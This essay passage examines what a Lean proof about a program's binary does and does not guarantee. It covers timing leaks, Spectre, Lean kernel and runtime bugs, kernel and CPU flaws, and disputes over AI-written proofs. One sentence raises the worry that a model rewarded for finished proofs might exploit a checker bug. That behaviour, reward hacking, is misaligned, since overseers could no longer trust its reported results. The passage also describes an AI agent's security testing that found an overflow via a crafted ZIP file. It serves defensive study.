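A model of instructions normally does not include execution time, so a theorem about it cannot rule out timing leaks. Suppose the PIN program from earlier used the short comparison routine that checks one byte at a time. That routine executes eight more instructions for each matching character. An attacker who could measure the difference could find the PIN by trying up to ten values for each digit in turn, which takes at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000.

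glibc's EVEX version compares 32 bytes at once, so it executes the same instructions wherever the first wrong digit is. Both routines satisfy the same specification, and a theorem about the program's output would hold for either.

Some leaks come from the processor itself. Researchers had proved that information in the seL4 kernel flows only where its security policy permits. Five years later, the Spectre attack violated that property on real processors. A processor saves time by starting instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them. If the program doesn't, the processor discards the results, but they leave traces in its cache that an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses. The model used in the seL4 proof didn't include these traces.

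One possible remedy is a leakage contract, which describes for each instruction what an attacker may learn from it, such as the address it reads. If leak(*x*, *s*) is everything an attacker learns from a run with public input *x* and secret *s*, the program keeps the secret when

for all *x*, *s* and *s′*: leak(*x*, *s*) = leak(*x*, *s′*)

The byte-by-byte routine fails this test because the number of instructions it executes depends on the PIN. But the reader must then trust the contract too. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing* (2025) reports tests in which a complex RISC-V processor design leaked more than its contract allowed.

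Timing matters for Zellic's theorem only if the program handles a secret and an attacker can measure the program's running time. A wallet or password checker would need a separate argument about timing.

### Lean and the code around a proof

A bug in Lean's kernel could let it accept a proof of a false statement. Xena mentions that Lean had such a bug, and a post-mortem appeared on 1 August 2026. Xena recommends further tests for AI-written proofs. It rejects as too simple the view, held by some people, that an AI's Lean proofs are worth little because a model rewarded for finished proofs might exploit such a bug.

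Zellic's project started six weeks after the post-mortem, so it presumably used a repaired version of Lean. The Lean version in the repository would show whether it did. Anyone worried about an undiscovered bug can run the proof through an independently written checker, which is unlikely to have the same bug. Repeating the check on another computer guards against hardware faults. When someone finds a new bug in Lean, Zellic can recheck old proofs with the repaired version, which takes computing time but little human work.

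Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for memory and files, has also had a serious bug. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that it was found when a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. Ten AI agents had written the library and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte restores the original. The theorems and documentation were removed before the attack so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library more than 105 million times.

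The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in the runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory, and it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers. For the largest possible *n*, the sum wraps around:

(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23

The program receives 23 bytes of memory and then copies all the available file data into it. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares an enormous size can trigger this error. The agent also found that the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs, uses the declared size without checking it. A file that declares a size of several exabytes makes the process run out of memory and crash.

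The runtime bug does not affect the program in Zellic's theorem, because that program uses glibc, not Lean's runtime. Lean's checker does use that runtime, but someone would almost certainly have to build a proof on purpose to exploit such a bug. An advantage of Zellic's approach is that its theorem covers the library code that allocates memory, so an overflow there that broke the security property would have blocked the proof. But the theorem could still hold for a program that crashes from lack of memory, because Zellic assumes that Linux never refuses memory.

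### Linux and the processor

A correct model can still fail to match a faulty kernel. In xv6, for example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that `kill(0)` could mark an unused entry in the kernel's process list as killed, so the next process to receive that entry died immediately after its creation. A similar bug in Linux could end a process after it had reached `main`, even though, by Zellic's theorem, every run that reaches `main` ends in the specified way.

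Another xv6 bug affected `exec`, which starts a new program. The kernel didn't tell the processor to refresh its instruction cache, so a new program could execute leftover instructions from an earlier one. x86 processors keep this cache up to date automatically, so this bug could not occur there, but a proof about a program's instructions still relies on the kernel to load them properly. Testers can record the system calls of a real process and check that the model permits every result, though this covers only situations that arise during the tests.

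Processors also have bugs. In 2023, Tavis Ormandy of Google disclosed Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors. An instruction that should fill part of a vector register with zeros could instead leave data there from another process. A model with the correct rule would have been wrong about these chips until AMD's update. Zenbleed doesn't affect Zellic's proof, which assumes a processor with AVX-512, a feature Zen 2 lacks. A similar flaw in a newer chip could affect it, and nobody can rule that out from the instruction manual, which describes how the chip should behave.

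### The checked file and the installed file

Someone may verify one version of a program and install another. Gunton found that the SP1 proofs came with no record of which version of SP1 they described, or which version of the official RISC-V model. Succinct later fixed the `JALR` bug in a new release, but Gunton had not tried to update the Lean proofs to match, so the link between the proofs and the code was weaker for users of that release.

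If a theorem is about one exact file, the user can check that the installed file is the same one by comparing the two files' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's bytes. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. The user must repeat the check after every update, but it takes less than a second.

A new release also needs a new proof. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed and recompiled xv6, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. They had the agent build tools for this, including scripts that update addresses throughout the proofs. This suggests that redoing the proofs need not be a serious obstacle for Zellic, although xv6 is small and each glibc update changes code that Zellic's proofs rely on.

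### The dispute over "formally verified"

Keles approves of proofs about binaries but considers the trusted part "still huge", since it includes the behaviour of the processor and Linux processes. A proof is harder to judge than a bug report, which concerns one case that anyone can try, because a proof covers every case and a single wrong definition can undermine it. Readers used to trust such definitions partly because verification took years and researchers had reputations to protect. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, which leaves far too few experts to review it.

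Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification argue that an AI model's translation of a program may not behave like the program. They cite a test in which Claude had to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude's description essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of a well-known paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions by several leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

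Neither criticism is about the proofs themselves. Runtime Verification also uses AI to write proofs and relies on Lean's kernel to check them, according to its *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*.

Defenders of AI-written proofs can reply that the trusted parts are small compared with the proofs. At 100 lines an hour, an expert would need about six and a half working weeks to review the trusted lines in the work on Signal by Chaudhuri and colleagues, and more than 30 years to review the proofs. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that a proof narrows the search for remaining bugs to side channels and mismatches between the specification and the world.

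People can also test the trusted parts. Andrews and Zhang had agents compare each Lean copy of a Python function with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about the copy. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this kind of comparison as a check that takes little effort.

The reply is more convincing for the model than for the statement. A tester can compare the model with a real processor, but has no similar way to compare the statement with what the program's owner wants. Tolmach and Klaus give an example of how easily a statement can go wrong. An AI system had to translate the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). It declared *x* to be a natural number, and the false claim became provable because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5.

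Their objection about translation applies to the rules for x86 and Linux, which somebody had to write from manuals and observation, but not to the program in Zellic's theorem. The proof uses the file's actual bytes, so no AI model had to reinterpret the source code. Keles's complaint about size applies only in part, because later proofs can reuse the x86 and Linux rules, but a reader who relies on the first proof needs every rule it uses to be right.

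Keles also wants people to name the program and the properties verified instead of calling software "formally verified". Zellic could easily do this, and it would prevent a likely misunderstanding. Readers may take "Zellic verified a glibc program" to mean that the program has no bugs, but the theorem establishes only one security property of one file under a list of assumptions.
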